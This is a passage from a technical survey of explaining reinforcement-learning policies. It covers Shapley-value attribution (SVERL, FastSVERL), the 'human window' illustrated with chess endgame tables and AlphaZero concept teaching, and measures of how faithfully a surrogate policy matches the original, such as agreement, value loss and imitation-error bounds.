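Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every subset C that does not contain i. The characteristic function f(C) is the average probability of the action over all states that match the current one on the features in C. The second bracket is the change in this probability when feature i is added to C.

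For the warehouse robot, we can leave out the battery, which has no effect, and treat the eight remaining states as equally likely.

| Available features | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| Only the blocked aisle, or only the parcel | 0.75 |
| Any set with the person, or both the aisle and the parcel | 1 |

The formula gives the same result as revealing the features one at a time and averaging over all six possible orders. Revealing the person raises the probability of stopping by 0.375 if it comes first, by 0.25 if second and by 0 if last. Each position is equally common, so the person's share is the average of these, 0.208. The aisle and the parcel get 0.083 each. The three shares add up to 0.375, the difference between the robot's probability of stopping in this state, which is 1, and its average probability of stopping.

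These numbers do not show that the person alone guarantees the action. They also depend on which feature values occur together, so an exact Shapley value can credit a feature that the policy never uses. Suppose the battery is low exactly when a person is near. Learning that the battery is low is then as informative as learning that a person is near, so the two features get 0.135 each, although the policy ignores the battery.

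An exact calculation requires f for all 2ⁿ subsets, and each value is an average over the states, so the number of operations is on the order of 2ⁿ times the number of states. With 20 yes-or-no features, explaining one decision takes about a trillion operations.

Unlike the smallest sufficient reason, Shapley values are often easy to approximate. A program can reveal the features in many random orders and average the change each one makes. In *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024) developed a more efficient version in which every sampled subset improves the estimates for all features at once. They proved that the estimates are right on average and bounded how much they vary. These guarantees assume that the program can get the exact value of f(C), but for a large policy f(C) also has to be estimated.

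### Attributing the expected return

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) presents the SVERL method, which applies Shapley values to an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome. Behaviour is the probability of an action, as in the robot example. The outcome is the expected return from the current state, also called the state's value. The prediction is an estimate of that value by the agent or an observer.

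An explanation of a policy's behaviour can be very different from an explanation of its outcome. For example, when moving carries no penalty, the robot on the three-by-four grid goes down from the top left corner. Its position affects that choice, because it makes other moves elsewhere. But if it chose a different move there and then went back to its usual policy, it would still reach the good exit. Its row and column therefore get credit for the action but none for the return.

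SVERL calculates the outcome for a subset C of the features by changing the policy only in the state being explained. The agent chooses its action in that state using only those features, with the averaged probabilities from the behaviour calculation, and follows the original policy in every other state. The characteristic function is the expected return of this altered policy.

Every pair of a state and a subset of features gives a different altered policy, and each policy needs its own value estimate. A problem with eight features and 53 states has 2⁸ × 53 = 13,568 such pairs, and one with 15 features and 100,000 states has more than three billion. Explaining behaviour requires only an average of known action probabilities for each pair, whereas explaining outcomes requires an estimate of all the rewards that follow.

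Estimating return also takes a lot of computation when the "features" are whole agents in a team. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, estimated each agent's contribution by simulating complete episodes with and without it. Each sample needs two episodes, so 1,000 samples for each of five agents would take 10,000 episodes.

### Learning to produce the explanations

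Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to produce SVERL's explanations. Their method, FastSVERL, does most of the computation during training and shares it across all states. A trained network can then give the Shapley values for any decision in a single pass. This makes sense for someone who needs many explanations, but it's a lot of computation for just one.

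For behaviour, training has two stages. The first network learns the characteristic function. Its input is a state with some features replaced by an impossible value, and it predicts the probability that the policy assigns to an action in the full state. It can't always be right, because different states look the same once some features are hidden. For example, the robot stops in three quarters of the states where the aisle is blocked. If only that feature is visible, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.75, which equals f(C).

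The second network, the Shapley model, outputs one number per feature. During training, the program draws random subsets of features and adjusts the network so that the numbers for the features in each subset C add up to about f(C) − f(∅), where ∅ is the empty subset. It draws very small and very large subsets most often, to match the weights in Shapley's formula.

The outputs still need a correction, because Shapley values must add up to the total change from no features to all of them. FastSVERL works out how far the outputs miss this total and divides the difference equally:

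φᵢ ≈ φ̂ᵢ + (1/n) × [ f(all features) − f(∅) − Σ φ̂ⱼ ]

For the warehouse robot, a perfectly trained network would output 0.275 for the person and 0.15 each for the aisle and the parcel. These add up to 0.575, which is 0.2 too much. Subtracting a third of the excess from each gives 0.208, 0.083 and 0.083, the exact Shapley values.

Explaining outcomes requires one more network. Beechey and Şimşek trained a single value function that takes the state to be explained and the subset of features as extra inputs, which avoids solving billions of separate problems. The function can learn from new episodes, in which the agent follows the altered policies, or from stored experience.

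Beechey and Şimşek proved that the behaviour and prediction explanations are exact under three assumptions. The networks must be flexible enough to represent the correct answers, training must reach the lowest possible error, and states must appear in training as often as they do under the policy. The guarantee covers only states that the policy visits. They have no such proof for the value function used in outcome explanations, because nobody has a general proof that this kind of deep reinforcement learning converges.

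### How accurate the learned explanations are

Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL mainly on versions of Mastermind, a game in which the agent must guess a hidden code. The features are the letters and clues on the board.

| Version | Features | States | Explanations they could compare with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-222 | 8 | 53 | Behaviour, prediction and outcome |
| Mastermind-333 | 15 | More than 100,000 | Behaviour and prediction |
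| Mastermind-443 | 24 | At least 43 million | None |
| Mastermind-453 | 30 | At least 3.5 billion | None |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | At least 280 billion | None |

In the smallest version, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour characteristic, the outcome characteristic and the outcome Shapley values. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which for probabilities would be larger than the blocked aisle's share in the robot example. The actual errors were below this limit, but a user who wants to rank features needs to know how far below.

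Shapley models that learned from an approximate characteristic function were also less accurate than those that learned from the exact one, because errors passed from the first network to the second. To explain behaviour, Beechey and Şimşek skipped the first network by replacing its prediction with the policy's action probability in one randomly chosen state that matches the visible features. Each value is a poor estimate, but the errors average out over training. In Mastermind-222, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values.

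In experiments on grids with different numbers of dimensions and side lengths, the number of training updates needed to reach a fixed error grew roughly polynomially with the number of states. For a given number of states, adding features made little difference, so the computation no longer has a separate factor of 2ⁿ. But each new feature usually multiplies the number of states, so the computation can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

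An exact explanation of one decision in the largest Mastermind version would take about 2 × 10²² operations, or some 600,000 years at a billion operations per second. FastSVERL makes explanations at this scale possible. Its behaviour networks settled after a similar number of updates in each of the three largest versions, about 1.1 to 1.3 million for the characteristic function and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the Shapley model, but this does not show that the explanations are correct.

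### Errors that the user cannot see

Beechey and Şimşek warn that the training loss, the error that the network minimises, does not measure the accuracy of the explanations, even when there are no exact values to compare them with. The characteristic network's loss should stay above zero because hidden features make some error unavoidable, and the user does not know how much. The Shapley model learns from the characteristic network's output, so it can fit that output well and still repeat its mistakes.

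The Shapley model can have a loss above zero even after perfect training. In the robot example, the lowest possible loss is about 0.004 because the effects of the features are not additive. For outcome explanations in the three largest versions of Mastermind, the final loss was 0.16, 0.63 and 0.76. The loss alone is not enough to tell whether it rose because the explanations got worse or only because the returns varied more.

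The correction can also hide mistakes. Suppose the robot's Shapley model outputs 0.175 for the person, 0.25 for the aisle and 0.15 for the parcel. After the correction, the shares are 0.108, 0.183 and 0.083. Before rounding, they add up to 0.375, as they should, but they still wrongly rank the aisle above the person. The user therefore can't tell from a correct total whether the individual shares are right.

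The explanation networks may also be less accurate in unusual states, because they train on states that the policy visits often. Someone investigating an accident may ask about a state that rarely came up in training. An explanation can also be out of date if the agent is still learning. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the agent and the explanation networks together, with one or two explanation updates per policy update, the explanation errors rose sharply while the policy was improving quickly. Ten or more explanation updates per policy update kept the errors fairly low.

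A plausible explanation is only weak evidence that the estimated Shapley values are accurate. In one position from Mastermind-463, FastSVERL gave most of the credit to recent guesses that together narrowed down the code, and almost none to empty rows. True Shapley values give irrelevant features zero credit, so the result for the empty rows is a useful check, but it does not test the sizes of the other shares. A better check is to estimate the Shapley values for a few important decisions separately by sampling. This is too slow to do for every state, but the spread of the samples shows how uncertain the estimates are, provided that the sampled states occur as often as they do under the policy.

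Some methods calculate exact Shapley values for a surrogate that imitates the policy, rather than for the policy itself. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, describe TabularSHAP, which trains a surrogate made of many decision trees and then uses a fast algorithm to calculate the trees' Shapley values. They applied it to a commercial basketball game with 520 features, where a direct calculation would involve 2⁵²⁰ subsets. The values can be exact for the trees but wrong for the policy where the two differ.

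## How complex a policy a person can follow

In the 1970s, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed a complete policy for one small chess ending. One player has a king and queen, the other has a king and rook, and the side with the queen can force a win from nearly every position. Thompson's program started from the checkmate positions, marked the positions from which a player can give checkmate on the next move, and kept working backwards. This took half a day on a mainframe, according to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*. The table had about 4 million entries and gave perfect play for both sides. ChessBase counts only 1.9 million positions, probably because it counts each arrangement of the pieces once, regardless of whose turn it is.

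At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win with the queen against the table's defence. Chess masters can normally win this ending against any human opponent, but Berliner and Day failed repeatedly. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* recounts, from a report by the AI researcher Donald Michie, that when the two players asked for the main ideas behind the defence, neither Thompson nor the program could answer. The table held a move for each position and nothing about plans or goals.

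Nobody had a description of the policy that a chess player could learn from, even though the table fitted on a 1970s computer and finding a move took a single look-up.

### The human window

Michie distinguished executing a policy, which means working out its action by hand, from understanding it, which means seeing how its actions serve the goal. Anyone could execute Thompson's table if it were printed like a telephone directory, but a person couldn't see from the moves alone how they serve the goal, and some would look wrong even to a master. A program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line of play to the end is at the opposite extreme. A person can easily understand it and check that it is correct, but can't execute it, because short-term memory fails after a few moves.

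Michie used the term "human window" for the region where the two abilities overlap. Van Emden and Vellino look for it by comparing four ways to program the queen-and-rook ending.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out at each move | Can a person execute it? | Can a person understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | A move for every position | Nothing | Yes | No |
| Rules for moves | A move for each class of positions | The class of the position | Yes | Yes, if the classes make sense to a chess player |
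| Rules for subgames | A short-term goal for each class of positions | The class, then a short search for the goal | Yes, if there are few subgames | Yes |
| Full search | The rules of chess | Every line of play to the end | No | Yes |

In chess, a short-term goal might be to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Such goals greatly reduce the search. If each side had only two moves to consider at every turn, looking 30 moves ahead would mean following 2⁶⁰ lines of play, more than a quintillion. Splitting those 30 moves into ten subgames of three moves each would leave 64 lines per subgame, or 640 in all. That is still a lot for a person, but a good player can dismiss most of them at a glance.

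Van Emden and Vellino also argue that the two programs in the middle would be the cheapest to run. Shrinking a table or speeding up a search brings diminishing returns, so a mixture of stored rules and short searches needs less hardware than either extreme. They admit that this matters only in an idealised market, since even the cheapest real computer can now hold the whole table. A cheap program can also be unreadable, as the polynomial coefficients of Bellman and Dreyfus show.

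In Michie's account, all the programs on this spectrum are equally complete and correct, so moving into the window loses no accuracy. He left open whether every task has a window. Van Emden and Vellino place their four programs on the spectrum by reasoning about them, without testing any players, and their argument assumes that someone can find a fairly small set of meaningful rules for the ending.

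### The Hoogovens steel mill

Michie thought that people could not supervise a system outside the window, and gave the example of a rolling mill at the steel company Hoogovens. In such a mill, a hot slab of steel passes through several sets of rollers, each of which makes it thinner. Each set has to run faster than the one before, and a mistake in the speeds can stop the whole line, which is extremely costly.

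Human operators controlled the mill at first. In the 1970s, the company handed control to a computer with accurate mathematical models. The results were still disappointing, so the company brought the operators back as supervisors who could override the computer if they suspected a fault. But the operators couldn't make sense of what the line did under computer control. They were tempted to step in when it was running as intended. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they should have.

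Van Emden and Vellino take the story from a 1977 magazine article and give no figures for the stoppages or the interventions. The story shows how supervision can fail when people can't follow a controller, but nobody built a more understandable controller for comparison, so it doesn't show that one would have worked.

### Predicting, memorising and trusting

Simulatability is how well a person can work out from the explanation what the policy will do in a given state. This is close to what Michie meant by executing a policy, and Thompson's table does very well by this standard. A mill operator needs simulatability to notice that the controller has departed from its policy. But if the policy itself is wrong for the situation, the operator can predict its action correctly and still miss the mistake. To catch it, the operator also has to know what the actions are for.

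A person can simulate a policy without memorising it, by looking up each move in a table. Someone who has memorised the best moves for a hundred positions may still not know what to do in a new one.

Trust in a policy is also distinct from the ability to predict its actions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of clinical decision support in which overly detailed explanations increased users' trust but also made them rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. The Hoogovens operators went from too little trust to too much without ever learning to predict the controller. Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing therefore doesn't measure simulatability. A direct test gives them a new state and compares their prediction with the policy's action,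 but many researchers count nodes or rules instead because it is easier.

### Seven items, or four

The best-known limit on what people can follow comes from the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the number is closer to four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. An item can be a chunk of information. In an example from Lage and colleagues, the letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who reads them one by one but three to someone who recognises the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA.

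A person can follow a written policy with more than seven rules because they need to remember only the step at hand. A balanced decision tree with 5,000 nodes leads to an action after about a dozen questions, and the reader can forget each one after answering it. Predicting a single action from this tree is tedious but feasible. Understanding what the policy does overall would require comparing about 2,500 leaves, which is far more than working memory can hold.

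### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues measured how different kinds of complexity in a set of written rules affect the people using them. They invented a system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Under one rule, an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy when it rains, should get dairy products or vegetables. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one that the researchers supplied, or decided whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong.

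The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed data from the 367 who passed a practice round and did not take extremely long over a question. They varied the number of rules from two to ten, the number of options in each rule's answer, the number of newly defined concepts from one to five, and how often the same conditions came up. The table gives the average effect of each change on the time people took to reach a correct answer.

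| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more option in each answer | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Writing concepts out in the rules instead of naming them | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

A new concept added as much time as five or six more lines. In this design, participants had to work through every concept but could skip lines that didn't apply, which explains some of the difference. The concepts had clear effects in both settings. After correction for the number of tests, extra lines and options had clear effects in only one setting, and repetition had no clear effect in either.

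None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think people dealt with the harder rules by taking longer. A supervisor in a rolling mill may not have the extra time. In another experiment they cite, on predicting house prices, people did make more mistakes when they tried to simulate longer explanations.

In the experiments on length, people were less accurate on "what if this fact changed?" questions than on predictions. Their odds of answering correctly were about a quarter as high for medicines and a fifth as high for meals. People who can predict a policy's action may therefore still struggle to say what would have changed it, which accident investigators often want to know.

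These experiments used short rules that the researchers wrote by hand, and each question was about a single decision. They give a rough idea of which kinds of complexity are hardest for a reader, but we can't tell from them how large a policy a person can follow.

### What the conditions mean

Participants took longer when the rules named the new concepts, even though this made the rules shorter. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite and suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. Their participants had also never seen the concepts before. In another experiment they cite, intermediate concepts people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

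The odd-or-even rule for 30 switches is easy to follow only because readers already know what an odd number is. Without that concept, they would need the enormous decision tree.

A familiar name can also make a rule easier to read. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes CIGOL, a program that invents concepts from examples. When a user entered two chess positions that were illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other, CIGOL proposed a rule with a new relation called p39 and prompted the user for a better name. The user typed "adjacent". The new name didn't change the number of conditions in the rule, but only the renamed version was easy for a chess player to read.

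The number of rules or nodes in a policy can be a misleading measure of how hard it is to follow. Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. A policy's length in a reader's own terms depends on what the reader already knows, which can change as the reader learns.

### Learning from a perfect table

John Roycroft, a specialist in chess endings, tested how far study can extend what a person can follow. In *Expert Against Oracle*, a paper attached to the report by Michie and Hayes-Michie, he describes learning the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. According to chess books since 1851, the side with the knight could draw by placing the knight next to a corner square with the king beside it. In 1983, Thompson's table of about 250 million positions showed that the side with the bishops wins from almost any position, though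 the win can take up to 66 moves.

Before he had full access to the table, Roycroft studied the ending for about three months, using books and a few sample solutions, and filled more than 200 pages with notes. He then played the bishops against the table from ten positions. He won eight and gave up on the other two after about 70 moves each. In total, the shortest possible wins would have taken 38% as many moves as he played.

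Roycroft then explored the table freely and played ten different positions. He won seven and gave up on two. A communication error ended the remaining game when he was nine moves from winning. His efficiency rose to 51.4%, or roughly two moves for every necessary one. He called such measures crude. With one player and ten positions in each test, the gain could also have come from practice or easier positions. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he had achieved at least partial mastery but could not master the whole ending.

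Most of the familiar chess principles were of little use, so Roycroft developed new concepts. One was the "box", a two-by-two block of squares that the bishops control and the enemy king cannot enter. To drive the king back, the player has to move the box one row forward, which requires both bishops to cross to the other side of the board. This concept helped Roycroft understand why the table sometimes moved a bishop far from the action.

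He had also studied the ending with a rook against a knight, which nobody fully understood before a computer solved it. When other researchers tested him against a table for that ending, he won without an inaccurate move. So through study he had mastered one ending completely and another partly.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A neural network may offer no table to study, but it may share some concepts with people. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be read from the network's internal activity. But the overlap has limits. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They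 could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones, and 50% is no better than guessing for a concept that is present half the time.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach people those concepts. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior ones and searched for patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the two. They kept the patterns that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve and that matched AlphaZero's games better than human games, and collected chess positions as examples of each.

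Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
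|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was small. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that the first round may have taught the players simply to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out.

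In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This detour weakened the black king's position enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead, even though it looks like a waste of time. If the pawn had still been on h7, the same sacrifice would have lost.

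A strong player can follow this reasoning once the moves are on the board, but Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the concept's examples have in common. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves even though no one could put the underlying idea into words. Even after improving, they missed more than half of the moves.

### Policies without a human pattern

This kind of study has not yet made every policy understandable. *Can we solve chess one day* (2010) looks at a position that could have arisen in a world championship game between Anand and Topalov. White can force checkmate in 99 moves, and the only winning first move is a small sidestep by the king, which the paper calls "a move neither of us understands".

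Michie and Hayes-Michie tried to find out whether experts could understand such play. With Roycroft's help, they sent 13 chess masters and analysts a perfect 71-move win from the ending with a queen against two bishops, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had put the others off, though some may have been busy.

The three who replied disagreed about the structure of the win. One saw no special phases. Another saw three, with breaks after moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third put the breaks around moves 5, 24 and 60, but wrote, "We 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" This master suspected that the computer's sequence had no organised pattern that a player could learn.

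The same master thought that teachers could still use invented patterns. A player needs only an organised procedure that wins, even if it takes more moves than necessary. Such a procedure would be a different policy from the one in the table and would often choose other moves. Its phases would not explain why the table's moves are best, but a person could follow it and win.

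## How the accuracy of an explanation is measured

A simplified policy that a person can follow will often choose different actions from the original. Researchers can count how often this happens, measure how much reward is lost as a result, or look for the state in which it does the most harm. The same simplified policy can do well on one of these measures and very badly on another.

### Agreement, value loss and worst-case error

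Let π be the original policy and π̂ the surrogate. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the weighted share of states in which the two choose the same action:

Agreement = Σ w(s) × [π̂(s) = π(s)]

The bracket counts as 1 if the actions match and 0 if they differ, and the weights w(s) add up to 1.

Value loss is the reward that the agent gives up, from a starting state s₀, if the surrogate takes control:

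Value loss = V(s₀, π) − V(s₀, π̂)

Here V(s, π) is the value of state s under policy π. Worst-case error ignores how likely each state is and looks for the largest single mistake in a set of states C:

Worst-case error = the maximum, over all s in C, of V(s, π) − Q(s, π̂(s))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and then following the original policy. The difference is therefore the value lost by taking one wrong action.

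*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) proposed a worst-case measure for models that make single predictions. It is the largest difference between two models' outputs over a set of inputs, C. The user decides how to measure the difference, and C should contain every input that could conceivably arise, even a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. Checking only whether the outputs match would be too coarse, because a single mismatch would give the worst possible score.

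This maximum is easy to find when both models are decision trees. Each leaf covers a block of inputs with one output, so a program only has to compare the leaves that overlap. A tree with 20 leaves and a tree with 500 have at most 10,000 pairs of overlapping leaves, however many inputs there are. Wei and colleagues have no equally efficient exact method for neural networks. They treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, since two models can differ for good reasons.

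### One surrogate, many scores

The shortened grid tree differs from the full tree only in the top right corner, where it sends the robot left instead of up.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement, all nine cells weighted equally | 89% |
| Agreement, weighted by visits, starting top left | 100% |
| Agreement, weighted by the full tree's visits, starting top right | 51% |
| Agreement, weighted by the shortened tree's visits, starting top right | 89% |
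| Agreement, weighted by how much the choice matters | 50% |
| Value loss, starting top left | 0 |
| Value loss, starting top right | 0.22 |
| Worst-case error | 0.20 |

Weighting by visits gives different results depending on which policy is in control. In the top right corner, the full tree pushes the robot up against the edge until it slips left, which takes ten steps on average. Under the shortened tree, the robot leaves the corner after 1.1 steps on average, so the disagreement there affects a much smaller share of its steps.

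*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) weights each state by how much the choice of action matters there, measured as the gap between the state's value and the value of its worst action. On the grid, this gap is zero in seven of the nine cells, because the robot can recover from any single wrong move. The gap is 1.6 in the top right corner and in the cell between the wall and the bad exit, the only two cells from which the robot can enter the bad exit. The shortened tree gives the right action in one of these two cells.

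The best weighting depends on what the explanation is for. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them suits someone who wants to know what the agent usually does, but it gives almost no weight to the rare states that matter in an accident investigation. Weighting all states equally gives those rare states more influence, but does the same for many states that may never arise.

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used equal weights for a game in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They compared a neural network with standard decision trees of depth two to nine on an even grid of 10,000 combinations of position and speed. Deeper trees agreed with the network more often, but the difference between the trees' values and the network's, estimated from 400 starting states,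 rose slightly with depth. The car normally starts at rest near the bottom of the valley, so many of the states on the grid may rarely come up in play.

### From wrong actions to lost reward

Bastani and colleagues proved an exact link between wrong actions and value loss:

Value loss = Σ over all steps of the average of V(s, π) − Q(s, π̂(s))

The average covers the states the agent reaches at each step when the surrogate is in control. On the grid, one wrong move in the top right corner adds 0.2 to the loss each time the robot makes it. The robot makes it 1.11 times on average, so the total loss is 0.22.

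A surrogate can match nearly every action and still earn no reward, because some actions matter far more than others. Bastani and colleagues constructed a decision problem with T steps in which the best policy earns a reward of T. A policy that always goes left matches the best action in all but a few steps, however large T is, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right differs from the best action in a substantial share of the steps, yet earns T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. With 300 steps and α set to 0.5, always going left earns 0 and always going right earns 299.5.

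### How small disagreements add up

Suppose a surrogate matches the original policy with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability that it matches at every step of a 200-step episode is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The surrogate still disagrees with the original only twice per episode on average, which may do very little harm. The larger danger is that a wrong action takes the agent into states that the original never visits, where the surrogate had nothing to imitate. Suppose a robot should turn left on odd-numbered steps and right on even-numbered ones, and the surrogate chooses each turn by reversing the one before, with a 1% chance of a slip. After one slip, every turn is wrong until a second slip corrects the order. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes a formula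 from earlier work that gives an average of 76 wrong turns in 200 steps.

Plain imitation trains the surrogate on states that the original visits. If the surrogate disagrees with the original in a share ε of those states, and each step can cost at most 1, then:

Value loss ≤ T²ε

The chance that the surrogate has made its first mistake by step t is at most tε. In the worst case, every step from then on adds 1 to the loss, so the worst-case expected loss over T steps grows with the square of T. Ross and colleagues note that the loss does grow this fast in some problems.

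For 200 steps and 1% disagreement, the bound is 400. The agent can't lose more than 200, so the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 2 would require 99.995% agreement. To confirm this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 60,000 independently sampled states with no disagreements.

The bound is tighter if ε measures disagreement in the states that the surrogate itself reaches. The value loss is then at most uTε, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the original policy takes over afterwards. With u equal to 1, the bound for the same example falls from 400 to 2, which is why the training method DAgger collects examples from the surrogate's own states. But u can be almost as large as T. When an agent balances a pole on a cart, for example, one wrong push can make the pole fall and lose all later reward.

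### Surrogates that cannot copy the original

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, a 2020 study of how much an imitator can learn from a limited number of examples, proves that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the original always gives the same action in the same state, the imitator trains with an error measure called log loss, and the set of policies the imitator can choose from includes the original. A small tree that imitates a large network usually fails the last condition.

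In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied imitators that can't represent the original policy exactly. In some of their examples, a good approximation exists, but plain imitation picks another whose error is larger by a factor that grows with the number of steps. So when imitation produces an inaccurate small tree, a more accurate tree of the same size may still exist.

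Experimental results are consistent with this. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained imitators to control simulated walking and running bodies. The original policy had access to the exact state of the body, while the imitator had only a few recent observations, which weren't always enough to determine the original's action. Plain imitation did much worse as episodes grew from 50 to 450 steps, even after Song and colleagues adjusted for episode length and prediction error. Foster and colleagues had found that length had little effect in similar tasks where the imitator could represent the original policy.

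Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous quantities, such as the force of a motor. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error can grow as fast as 2ᵀ in a continuous-control setting. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder when states and actions are discrete.

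### ReShap: three surrogates in three games

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) measured agreement and reward for surrogates of game-playing agents. In MsPacman, the agent eats pellets and avoids ghosts, with nine possible actions. In RoadRunner, it flees a coyote, with 18 possible actions. In LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft with four engine commands. Qian and colleagues trained a neural network for each game with each of three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C.

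Qian and colleagues then recorded every state and action as the agents played 1,000 episodes per game. For the two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, a network condensed the screen images into 16 numerical features. LunarLander already has eight features with a physical meaning, such as height, speed and angle. The researchers fitted a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to all the recorded states and actions as surrogates. The logistic regression calculates a weighted score for each action and picks the highest-scoring one. The linear regression calculates a single number and rounds it to the number of an action. Qian and colleagues also calculated Shapley values to show which features influenced the agent, but did not use them to build the surrogates.

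The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

| Game and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| MsPacman, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
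| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table omits the A2C agents in the Atari games because they took the same action in every recorded state. A tree with a single leaf matches such an agent perfectly, so high accuracy on these agents can't be used to judge the method.

Linear regression did badly because it treats the action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If left and right fit a state equally well, the model predicts their average, 2, which fires the main engine.

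For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree agreed with the original in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of the original's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. Return is a sensible main measure for choosing a controller, but not for judging an explanation.

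### Better than the original, but unfaithful

The logistic regression chose a different action from the DQN agent in 27% of states and received almost twice as much reward. The formula of Bastani and colleagues implies that this is possible only if some of those different actions were better than the agent's. An engineer who studied the regression to learn why the agent lands badly would therefore be studying a policy that lacks some of the agent's faults. Studying the tree could instead lead the engineer to expect failures that the agent avoids.

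The percentage gain may overstate the improvement. Qian and colleagues count the DQN agent among the weaker ones, and a modest increase in points can be a large percentage of a low return.

Two policies can also earn equal returns while behaving differently. When steps carry no penalty, the grid robot can leave the top left corner by moving down or by pushing left against the edge until it slips down. Both ways lead to the good exit with certainty, so the value loss is zero.

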